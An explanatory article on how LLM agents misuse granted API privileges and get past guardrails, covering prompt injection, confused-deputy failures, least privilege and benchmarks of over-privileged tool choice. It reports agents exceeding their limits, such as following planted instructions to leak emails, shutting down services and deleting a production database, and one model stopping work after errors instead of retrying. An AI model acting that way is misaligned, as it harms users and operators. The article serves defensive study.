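# How LLM agents misuse API privileges and get past guardrails when they act

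## How a model's output becomes an action

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent also produces requests that can make other software send money, delete files or change who has access to an account. It sends these requests through application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of operations that services offer to other programs. It also needs a credential, such as a secret key or token, which the service accepts as proof of permission. A company gives the agent the credential to do a job, but the agent may use it for something the company would have forbidden.

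Developers try to prevent this with guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, including refusal training, filters, approval prompts and access rules. A guardrail's position between the request and the result affects what it can catch, so it helps to follow a single request from start to finish.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to answer support email from buyers about their orders and from sellers about their earnings. The agent has two tools, which are functions the model can request by name. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and sends that amount back to the buyer. `update_payout_account` takes a seller's identifier and a bank account number, and changes the account where the marketplace pays that seller.

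A buyer emails the marketplace to say that order 4417 arrived broken and to ask for a £40 refund. The email goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that reads the model's output, runs any tool calls in it and returns the results. The harness combines the marketplace's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the buyer's email into one sequence of text, and passes it to the model.

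The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names `issue_refund` and gives values for its arguments (order 4417 and £40). The tool call is only text, and no money moves until the harness runs it.

The harness checks that the request is well formed, finds the matching function and sends a request to the payment service with the marketplace's credential attached. The credential never needs to appear in the model's context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping it out, because a secret that enters the context spreads into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. This protects the secret from theft but does little to prevent misuse. The same paper points out that an agent that holds no secret can still make an authorised but destructive call.

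The payment service checks the credential, which is valid and covers refunds. The service never receives the email, so it cannot check the claim about the broken goods. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), such credentials, including OAuth tokens, establish who the agent is but not which individual calls it may make. An OAuth token can carry a scope such as "may issue refunds", but that scope covers a class of operations and does not specify whether the agent may issue this refund on this order.

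The service then records the refund, sends the money and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the model's text and runs the model again. This time the model writes a reply to the buyer, and the loop ends.

The harness would have attached the same credential to a refund on any other order, or to a change of payout account, no matter who had written the email. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning access that applies to everything a program does, regardless of who asked for it or why. The opposing principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its current task needs. Resolving the buyer's complaint required one refund on one order, but the agent could refund every order and redirect every seller's earnings. The term for this excess access in lists of security risks is "excessive agency".

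### The execution stage

In the execution stage, the harness carries out a proposed tool call and something outside the model changes. Several analyses separate this stage from what comes before. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an agent framework that people direct through messaging apps and that can run privileged operations on their machines. The paper divides an agent's operation into five stages, which fit the support agent as follows.

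| Stage | In the support agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The harness loads the system prompt and the two tools | A plugin is malicious, or a tool has too much access |
| Input | The buyer's email enters the model's text | Text in the email passes for an instruction from the marketplace |
| Inference | The model reasons over the email and any stored notes | A false note in memory skews this case and later ones |
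| Decision | The model picks `issue_refund` and fills in the arguments | The model picks the wrong tool, order or amount |
| Execution | The harness sends the call and the payment service acts on it | The mistake becomes a payment or a changed record |

Other papers divide the process differently. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a defence design from an overlapping team, calls the third stage "memory" and moves the reasoning into the decision stage. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) uses four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. The interaction layer covers traffic with other agents and with shared memory. All three schemes have a separate stage or layer for the point at which a plan takes effect.

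That separation is useful because a fault can begin at one stage and do damage at another. A poisoned email might enter at the input stage, leave a false note in the agent's memory and affect a payment a week later. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection, the planting of instructions in what a model reads, as a way into the system rather than as the final harm. Checks on the email and the memory may both miss the problem. A check between decision and execution is the last chance to refuse the call before it does any harm.

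### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

If a chatbot misstates the refund policy, an employee can correct it before any money moves. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with an agent, which "has already acted" by the time anyone can object to its incorrect action. In *PARALLAX*, a proposal to separate the software that reasons from the software that executes, Fokou (2026) calls this a difference of kind, not degree. That is a little strong, since people do act on bad advice, and the harm is then just as real. But people sometimes notice that advice is bad before they act on it, and an agent that acts by itself removes that chance.

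The wrong action also uses real authority. When the support agent changes a payout account, the service receives a valid credential from a known client, so there is no forged signature or stolen password to detect. The content of the call may not reveal the problem either. Fokou gives the example of deleting a file, which is harmless for a temporary file but serious for a configuration file. Similarly, a legitimate call to `update_payout_account` can look exactly like one that sends the seller's money to a stranger.

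Some of these actions are irreversible, though often not immediately. The marketplace can change a payout account back in seconds, but if it has already sent the seller's earnings to a stranger's bank account, the seller may never get the money back. A mistaken refund is harder to undo than the account change but easier to recover than the payout, because the marketplace knows who received it.

### Guardrails and the ways past them

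The common kinds of guardrail are these:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- System-prompt rules tell the model, in ordinary language, what it must not do.
- Input filters screen text before the model reads it.
- Output filters screen what the model produces before it goes any further.
- Model judges are further language models that assess the agent's plan or proposed call.
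- Human approval makes the harness wait until a person confirms the call.
- Capability gating decides in advance which tools an agent can see and call.
- Per-call authorisation decides, for each call and its actual argument values, whether it may run.
- Sandboxing runs the agent's code in an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the system.

People get past these measures in two ways. In a direct bypass, someone gets an agent to do what a guardrail forbids by addressing it as a user would. For example, a buyer might argue with the support agent until it refunds an order outside the policy, or use a jailbreak, a prompt built to get a model past its refusal training. In an indirect bypass, someone achieves the forbidden effect by a route the guardrail does not check, such as retrieved content, another tool or a chain of calls. If the marketplace screens the text of emails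 but not their attachments, an attachment is such a route.

The best-known indirect route is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them. This works because the model takes in the system prompt and the hostile text through the same mechanism, and nothing in its design marks one as trusted and the other as data. Deng and colleagues showed this on OpenClaw with a web page that contained a planted instruction. The agent retrieved the page and printed a string the attacker chose instead of doing the user's task.

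Printing text is harmless, but an agent with tools can also be made to take harmful actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The user asks for a summary of an email thread, and a hidden instruction in one of the messages leads the agent to send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. The agent does this using only the user's own permissions.

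Direct and indirect injection differ in how an attacker's text arrives, whereas direct and indirect bypass differ in whether the route avoids the guardrail's monitoring. An agent that happens to find an unmonitored route on its own has therefore bypassed the guardrail indirectly without any injection.

### Where a failure starts

An agent may take a harmful action because someone has deceived it. For example, a stranger emails a marketplace a message containing a planted instruction, and the support agent replaces a seller's bank account details with the stranger's. Deng and colleagues call this adversary an external content attacker, someone who has no access to the system and can influence the agent only through the web pages, files and API responses it reads. Security engineers call the deceived agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of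 someone who lacks that authority.

In other cases, the user openly asks for something they have no right to. For example, a buyer gives the number of a neighbour's order and asks for the refund. The agent understands the request but grants it because no part of the system checks whose order it is. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not catch this, since the request contains none. *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes compliance with a non-owner's instructions among the attack classes it draws from an earlier collection, *Agents of Chaos*. It proposes tying an agent's permissions to the verified identity of whoever sends each message.

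An agent can also act badly without an attacker. In one of the OpenClaw cases, a user asked for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and stopped services without authorisation, eventually making the whole system inaccessible. Deng and colleagues describe the steps as locally justifiable and trace the drift to an ambiguous instruction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* observes that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, in which case the only thing wrong is the action itself.

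Real cases mix these origins, especially for the support agent, which receives both customers' requests and strangers' content by email. For example, someone who impersonates a seller to request a new payout account is deceiving the agent and also asking for something they have no right to. The distinction still matters when choosing a control. Verifying the sender's identity would stop the neighbour's refund and probably the false seller, but it would not have helped in the firewall case, where the user was who they claimed to be.

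### What the taxonomies call these failures

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) sort nine threats into five domains. Two of the threats concern the path from reasoning to action. One of these, "reasoning path hijacking", is the manipulation of the steps by which an agent reaches a decision, so that the conclusion serves the attacker while the logic still appears consistent. In their example, an attacker slips contradictory evaluation criteria into the input of an agent that processes financial documents. The agent then approves transactions that break compliance rules and gives justifications that pass a superficial check. This is a form of induced reasoning, in which supplied premises, framing or obstacles make a forbidden or unintended action look justified to the agent.

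"Unauthorized action execution" is one name for manipulating an agent into using tools in ways that violate its intended permissions. It includes chains of individually harmless operations that together produce an unauthorised result. In one example, an attacker embeds database commands in a document's metadata, and an agent whose job is to classify documents runs them as queries.

One attack on the support agent could fit both definitions. A false policy notice in an email might lead the agent to conclude that sellers' accounts need "correcting", which is hijacked reasoning, and the resulting call to `update_payout_account` would be the unauthorised action. The authors rate both threats as high in likelihood and critical in impact. They base these judgements on literature, theory and a review by seven researchers and practitioners, and say the framework has not yet been tested with extensive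 attacks on live systems. Neither definition covers the firewall case, because both require an attacker.

The more widely used list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts. The entries run from ASI01 (agent goal hijack) to ASI10 (rogue agents). ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation) and ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) deal most closely with privileges.

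Tool misuse is easy to confuse with identity and privilege abuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures with 451 OWASP-coded records, uses a working rule to separate them. A record counts as tool misuse if the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. It counts as identity and privilege abuse if the failure involves abuse of credentials, delegation, authorisation or inherited privileges. One record can have several codes.

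Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP agentic project, gives one example of tool misuse and one of privilege abuse. In the first, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as clearing out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and it deletes them and sends the data outside with an email tool it was allowed to use. In the second, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a lower-privilege agent during a handoff, and an attacker's request to that agent makes a private repository public.

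Under the registry's rule, a poisoned email that makes the support agent redirect a seller's earnings is tool misuse, because the marketplace granted the agent that tool. Narajala and Narayan would call the same event unauthorised, because they judge it against the permissions somebody intended. The marketplace meant the agent to change an account only when its owner asked, but the credential it issued allows any change. The labels differ because the marketplace never turned its intention into a rule that software could enforce.

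OWASP's list also covers failures with no attacker. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrates rogue agents with an incident at the coding platform Replit, in which an agent deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos defines the entry to include both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that drift from their purpose, so the entry's code alone does not show which happened.

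### Where the research has looked

Researchers have studied what agents read far more than what they do. Hossain and colleagues searched six databases, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of LLM agents. Of these, 56 (66%) covered the perception layer, where input arrives, and 4 (4.7%) covered the action layer, where tools run. Thirty-five covered the brain layer and 24 the interaction layer. Some papers counted towards more than one layer, so the figures add up to more than 85.

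Hossain and colleagues think researchers have studied attacks on a model's input more than attacks through its tool calls mostly because input attacks are easier to test. Testing one requires only access to the model and often a single exchange, whereas a study of tool calls needs a working agent with realistic tools for it to damage. Early work on language models also concentrated on manipulating prompts, and later researchers continued it. Datasets for prompt injection and jailbreaking existed before datasets for agents. Hossain and colleagues infer this explanation from the pattern of papers and do not test it, but it is consistent with their other counts of 36 papers on prompt injection, 3 on code injection and 2 on sandbox escapes. The few action-layer papers were also harder to reproduce, with an average score of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for perception-layer papers.

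The 4.7% figure probably exaggerates the neglect. The review classifies vulnerabilities mainly by where the attack originates, so a study in which a poisoned email leads to a fraudulent payment falls primarily under perception, even if the researchers measured the payment. The review's table of vulnerabilities also cites nine different works under the action layer, not four, though even nine would leave a gap of about six to one. The claim that this attention is out of line with real-world risk rests on the authors' judgement of severity, because they counted papers, not incidents.

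A newer survey suggests the balance may be shifting. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that the dominant topics were prompt injection and attacks that take over an agent's course of action through its tools. It gives no count by layer to compare with the earlier survey's.

The imbalance affects defences too. Most studies in the 85-paper review report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wants or, in some studies, only attempts it. Lowering this rate on a set of known malicious prompts shows that a filter recognises those prompts, but doesn't show whether the payment service would refuse the call if one got through. Hossain and colleagues found no method in the 85 papers that directly detects anomalies at the point of execution. The closest was one paper on monitoring how agents use their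 tools.

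## How agents come to hold more access than their tasks need

The permissions of the credential attached to a bad call determine whether a payment service refuses it. A company usually sets these permissions when it connects an agent to its services, before it knows which tasks the agent will receive. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, point out that giving an agent a tool also gives the tool's privileges to the agent and its underlying model. Those privileges are often far broader than the task requires.

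### How access reaches an agent

The simplest credential is an API key, a string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Developers often store keys in environment variables, named values that programs running in the same environment can read. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of cloud-hosted agents, describes a coding agent that needs a command shell to run tests. Every command in that shell can read the stored keys, including commands unrelated to testing.

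OAuth tokens are narrower because they work only within the scopes that a user or administrator has approved, but a scope can still be very wide. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counted the methods that Google's published scopes allow. An agent that needs to read a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use the `bigquery` scope, which authorises 286 methods across 10 services and lets it change data. Software requested more access than it needed before agents existed, too. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites Dimova and colleagues, who found that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need.

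A service account is an identity that belongs to software instead of a person, and a company may use a single one for everybody's requests. Goel gives the example of an agent that helps developers across an organisation and runs under the organisation's credentials. A developer who has no access to a repository can still get its contents by asking the agent to fetch them, because the repository's access rules are applied to the agent's account rather than the developer's.

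Finally, an agent may act through the user's own session, either in a browser where the user is already logged in or with a token that carries the user's rights. This fixes the problem with the shared account, since the agent can do no more than the user could. But a user can do far more than any one request requires. An employee who wants a summary of one email thread may give the agent access to a whole mailbox.

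All four become ambient authority once the harness attaches them to every call, and that authority can also grow. In another of Goel's scenarios, a sandboxed agent can start the company's deployment pipeline, the automated process that builds and releases software. The pipeline has production credentials, so the agent can indirectly make changes that its sandbox would have blocked.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

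OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its separate top 10 for LLM applications, divides the problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The marketplace's support agent could have all three.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools its job doesn't require. If sellers can already change their bank details on the website after logging in, the support agent doesn't need `update_payout_account`. Unneeded tools often come bundled with ones the agent needs. In OWASP's example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them.

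An agent has excessive permissions when a tool it needs can access more than the task requires. The support agent's refund tool has this fault because its credential covers every order. OWASP describes the same fault in an extension that should read one user's files but connects with an account that can open everyone's.

An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take actions with serious consequences without confirmation. The support agent might sometimes need to issue large refunds, but if it can send £4,000 without approval from a person or a separate check, one mistake costs £4,000.

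To fix these, the marketplace would remove the payout tool from the harness, limit refunds through the payment service's own permissions, and require approval for large amounts. OWASP advises putting authorisation in the downstream system instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. It updated its list in 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes excessive agency in terms of the same three excesses, which matter more now that companies connect agents to outside tools and data.

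### Least privilege as a set of calls

The principle of least privilege is half a century old. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the version that security engineers still use: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. Both reasons apply even when there is no attacker, so the principle suits agents, which make many mistakes on their own.

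*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond those minimally required to fulfil the user's intent. Formally, a request *q* has a minimal set of actions *T*, and the agent escalates if it takes any action outside *T*. Both tool calls and messages to other agents count as actions, and an action includes its arguments.

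For the buyer with the broken goods, *T* contains one tool call, a £40 refund on order 4417. *G* is the set of all calls the agent's credential permits. If the marketplace has 10,000 orders and 2,000 sellers, *G* contains refunds on the other 9,999 orders, refunds of other amounts on order 4417, and changes to 2,000 payout accounts. Everything in *G* but not in *T* is excess access. If the agent refunds £400 on order 4417, it has escalated, even though it used the right tool on the right order.

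Privilege escalation usually means that a user gains access they did not have, for example by exploiting a bug to become the administrator of a Linux server. In Ji and colleagues' sense, an agent can escalate without gaining any access, because *G* already contained the call. Applying least privilege means shrinking *G* towards *T*. If the two were equal, the service would reject every escalation.

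The definition may be too strict. A careful agent might check the buyer's order history before issuing a refund, to see whether the complaint is plausible. Read literally, the definition counts that check as an escalation because the refund would go through without it, although most companies would want the agent to check.

### Why nobody knows the smallest set beforehand

The bigger difficulty is finding *T*, which Ji and colleagues describe as "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". Their enforcement system, SEAgent, applies general rules about tools and data instead of computing *T* for each request.

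The £40 refund is an easy case because the email names the order and the amount. Suppose the buyer writes only that their last order was wrong and asks the marketplace to sort it out. The agent has to find the order, work out what went wrong and choose between a refund and a replacement, so the calls it needs depend on what it reads. Sending a replacement creates a new order, and no list of permissions drawn up beforehand could have named it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with this situation, in which a properly authorised call returns a resource that the existing permissions don't cover.

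One response is to require users to be more precise. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAUTH, a system that permits only the operations a task implies and asks the user about anything else. Its tests include vague tasks and refined versions of them, and PAUTH is supposed to block calls from the vague ones. This is safe, but customers usually write vague requests, which trigger a permission dialog.

Another response is to have a model predict the permissions a task needs before the task starts. The AuthBench benchmark tests this, and according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models both withhold access that the task needs and grant access that it doesn't.

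Sometimes no single smallest set of permissions exists for a task. Xu generated tasks from Microsoft's and Google's tables of which permissions authorise which operations, then looked for the smallest sufficient grant for each task. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and 3.2% of Google tasks, two or more grants were each sufficient, none could be reduced, and none contained another. In the BigQuery task, for example, an alternative to the `bigquery` scope reaches 27 services instead of 10 but can only read. A company should prefer the read-only scope if it is worried about corrupted data and `bigquery` if it is worried about leaks. Because Xu built the tasks from the vendors' tables, the percentages don't show how often working agents face such a choice.

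In the same study, Xu simulated agents that acquire access only as each step requires it, across 23,448 Google workflows. In 98.8–99.5% of them, the agent ended up with the smallest grant that covered the whole workflow. So an agent may not need to know *T* in advance, at least on a catalogue like Google's, where few tasks have more than one minimal grant, if it can ask for access as it goes, though a person or system would still have to answer each request.

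### A small experiment on excess access

Goel tested what an agent does with access it doesn't need. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple mitigation, for 80 runs. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task, for example by reading a secret or using a privileged tool without need.

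| Scenario | Mitigation | Unsafe runs, before → after | Successful runs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when file tools would do | List of allowed tools | 4 → 0 of 10 | 7 → 6 of 10 |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | Content filter | 9 → 5 of 10 | 10 → 10 of 10 |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Cleaned environment | 10 → 0 of 10 | 10 → 10 of 10 |
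| Pipeline scripts send secrets out | Policy check | 10 → 0 of 10 | 10 → 10 of 10 |

In the first row, which involves no attacker, the agent turned to the shell in four runs out of ten, although the task needed only files. The content filter did worst, and Goel explains that planted instructions are hard to tell from legitimate content when they appear in material the task requires. Removing access worked every time, but the setup partly guarantees this result, since an agent cannot read secrets that are no longer there.

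Ten runs of four invented scenarios on one model are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and Goel presents the experiment as an illustration. The drop in task success in the first row reflects a single run. The broader argument is that many of these risks come from how companies deploy agents and not from new vulnerabilities, and it is supported more by the scenarios than by the numbers.

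### What a vault fixes

One remedy for credential misuse is to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* follows a leaked credential through five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. In the marketplace's case, a developer might paste the payment key into the support agent's system prompt (introduction). Logs and stored conversations then copy it (propagation). Later, a planted instruction or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the key (trigger). The payment service accepts the call because the key has broad rights (execution), and the key keeps working for anyone who has it until someone revokes it (persistence).

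A vault lets an agent use a credential without holding it. The agent names a connector, such as "GitHub", and trusted software outside the agent's reach adds the credential to the request, but only if the request goes to the connector's registered address. In September 2026 the researchers, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own vault from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. They looked for credentials in environment variables, files and outgoing requests, and tried to get the vault to send a credential to the wrong site. The vault passed all 16 checks. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded without the code that made it ever holding the key.

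The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connector with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't limit what the provider lets the credential do. These scores are the researchers' judgement, unlike the 16 checks, but those checks are few and come from the vendor.

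### How often agents choose more privilege than they need

An agent may choose a more powerful tool even when one with lower privileges would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures this. It has 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have ordinary privileges and three have higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip the validation.

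In one study of eleven models, researchers made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models most often chose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped safety checks, and less often tools that affected more people or systems than the task concerned.

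Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. Most of their rates were of a similar order to the original ones, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the set-up. When no call failed, two Qwen models chose a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, so most of their over-privileged choices were workarounds after a failed call.

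The rerun also exposed a weakness in the measure. The benchmark stops counting the use of a powerful tool against an agent once it has tried all three ordinary tools, although each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the official measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The official score is too lenient, though the higher figure is harsh because the agent could not have known that a retry would succeed.

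Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. The models' scores for harmful behaviour fell steeply, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. That makes sense, since a request to update an employee's manager isn't harmful and the model has no reason to refuse it. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices did more, lowering the rate to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B.

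Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler approach, stating each tool's privilege in its description. This reduced over-privileged choices on every model that often made them, by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. The share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

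ToolPrivBench uses simulated tools, and its designers discarded cases where the difference in privilege was unclear, so real choices will often be less clear. The models it tested are also not the newest. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports that FORTIS, a similar benchmark that includes the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also found substantial over-privilege.

### The case for broad access

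Companies have reasons to give agents broad access. An agent that lacks a permission halfway through a task either fails or stops to ask, and both defeat the purpose of having an agent. Some restrictive designs also greatly reduce performance. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which confines each tool to its own compartment, and found that task success fell by up to 34% and that it wrongly flagged up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools. Asking a person is slow, and Goel warns of approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic uses a classifier to reduce permission prompts, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* notes that it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions.

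A company that judges an agent by completed tasks can also mistake caution for failure, and would then be tempted to give the agent more access or replace it with a less cautious model. In Parkinson and colleagues' rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misused a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone.

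Claude did not need more access, because it already had the powerful tools and a second try with an ordinary one would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues told it to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating, its completion rate rose to 32.0% and its use of powerful tools fell from 7.9% to 2.0%. Completion also rose on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, but fell by three or four percentage points on two other models. The effect of restriction on task completion also varies with the design. SEAgent matched the task success of an unprotected agent in its developers' tests, and three of Goel's four mitigations did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

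The case for broad access is strongest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A support agent can reasonably look up any order that belongs to the person writing to it, or refund £40 without asking anyone. The case is much weaker for `update_payout_account`, where skipping approval saves a seller a few minutes but a mistake can cost them a month's earnings.

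## Authorised calls made for the wrong party: the confused deputy

When the support agent redirects a seller's earnings, the marketplace's credential authorises the call, but the seller never asked for it. Software had this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), an article about a lost billing file, gave the problem its name.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

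In the late 1970s Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a Fortran compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there.

The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

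Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them all. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not refuse to write to the directory where it was installed, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission.

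Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but when it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. The engineers added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection.

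Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. Under this scheme, a customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who is not allowed to write to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability to write to it.

The support agent is in much the same position as the compiler. A buyer who quotes a neighbour's order number only identifies the order, and the permission to act on it comes from the marketplace's credential. The same model with the same instructions would have been harmless before the marketplace connected it to the payment service.

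### What changes when the deputy is an agent

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identify three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic, its authority passes through a long chain of parties, and the hostile request arrives as content.

The compiler did the same thing every time someone gave it the billing file's name, so an engineer could reproduce the fault and confirm a repair. An agent may ignore a planted instruction many times and then follow a reworded version, so testing gives a success rate instead of a yes or no. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested 19 models. On average, the attack succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs as judged by a model, and in 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check.

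No model in the benchmark explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so most runs that ended safely included no objection that might have alerted the operator. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user can't assume from a good result that nothing else happened.

Tymshare's customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, but a planted instruction can be anywhere in the material an agent reads, and its writer may never use the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command so that the database never runs them, but language models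 enforce no such separation between data and instructions.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a company that uses a language model can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage it does.

Hardy's remedy still helps, up to a point. If the buyer's login gave the agent only a reference to order 4417, no email could make it refund another order. But when an agent holds references from several parties at once, the model chooses which to use, whereas in the compiler a programmer would have written code to choose the right capability for each file. One party's text can therefore influence how the model uses another's authority. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies the capability approach from end to end.

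Even carefully chosen permissions cannot prevent some leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. For example, the support agent needs permission to email buyers, but that permission alone does not stop it from putting one customer's address in a reply to another.

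### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a condition that software could test. They write *R* for the set of permitted pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. A user's own calendar forms such a pair with that user, and a colleague's calendar may not. The agent has its own pairs in *R*. When an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, it is a confused deputy if

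(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee logs in and asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, because it carries out administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the database accepts them and returns the salaries, so the employee can read records they could not have opened themselves.

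The system checks the agent's permission when it should check the employee's. Nobody has deceived the agent. If the head of human resources typed the same words, the agent could properly run the same query, because (user, target) would be in *R*. A filter that receives only the request cannot distinguish the two cases. The refund on a neighbour's order also meets the condition, with the buyer as the user and the neighbour's order as the target.

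Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", the property that an agent follows instructions only from authorised sources. The case fits their formal definition poorly, because their test for this property passes whenever the source of the instruction is authenticated, as the employee is. Their "data isolation" property fits better, since its test checks whether the source of a call's arguments has permission to reach the call's destination. A developer who implemented only the source authorization test as written would let the salary request through.

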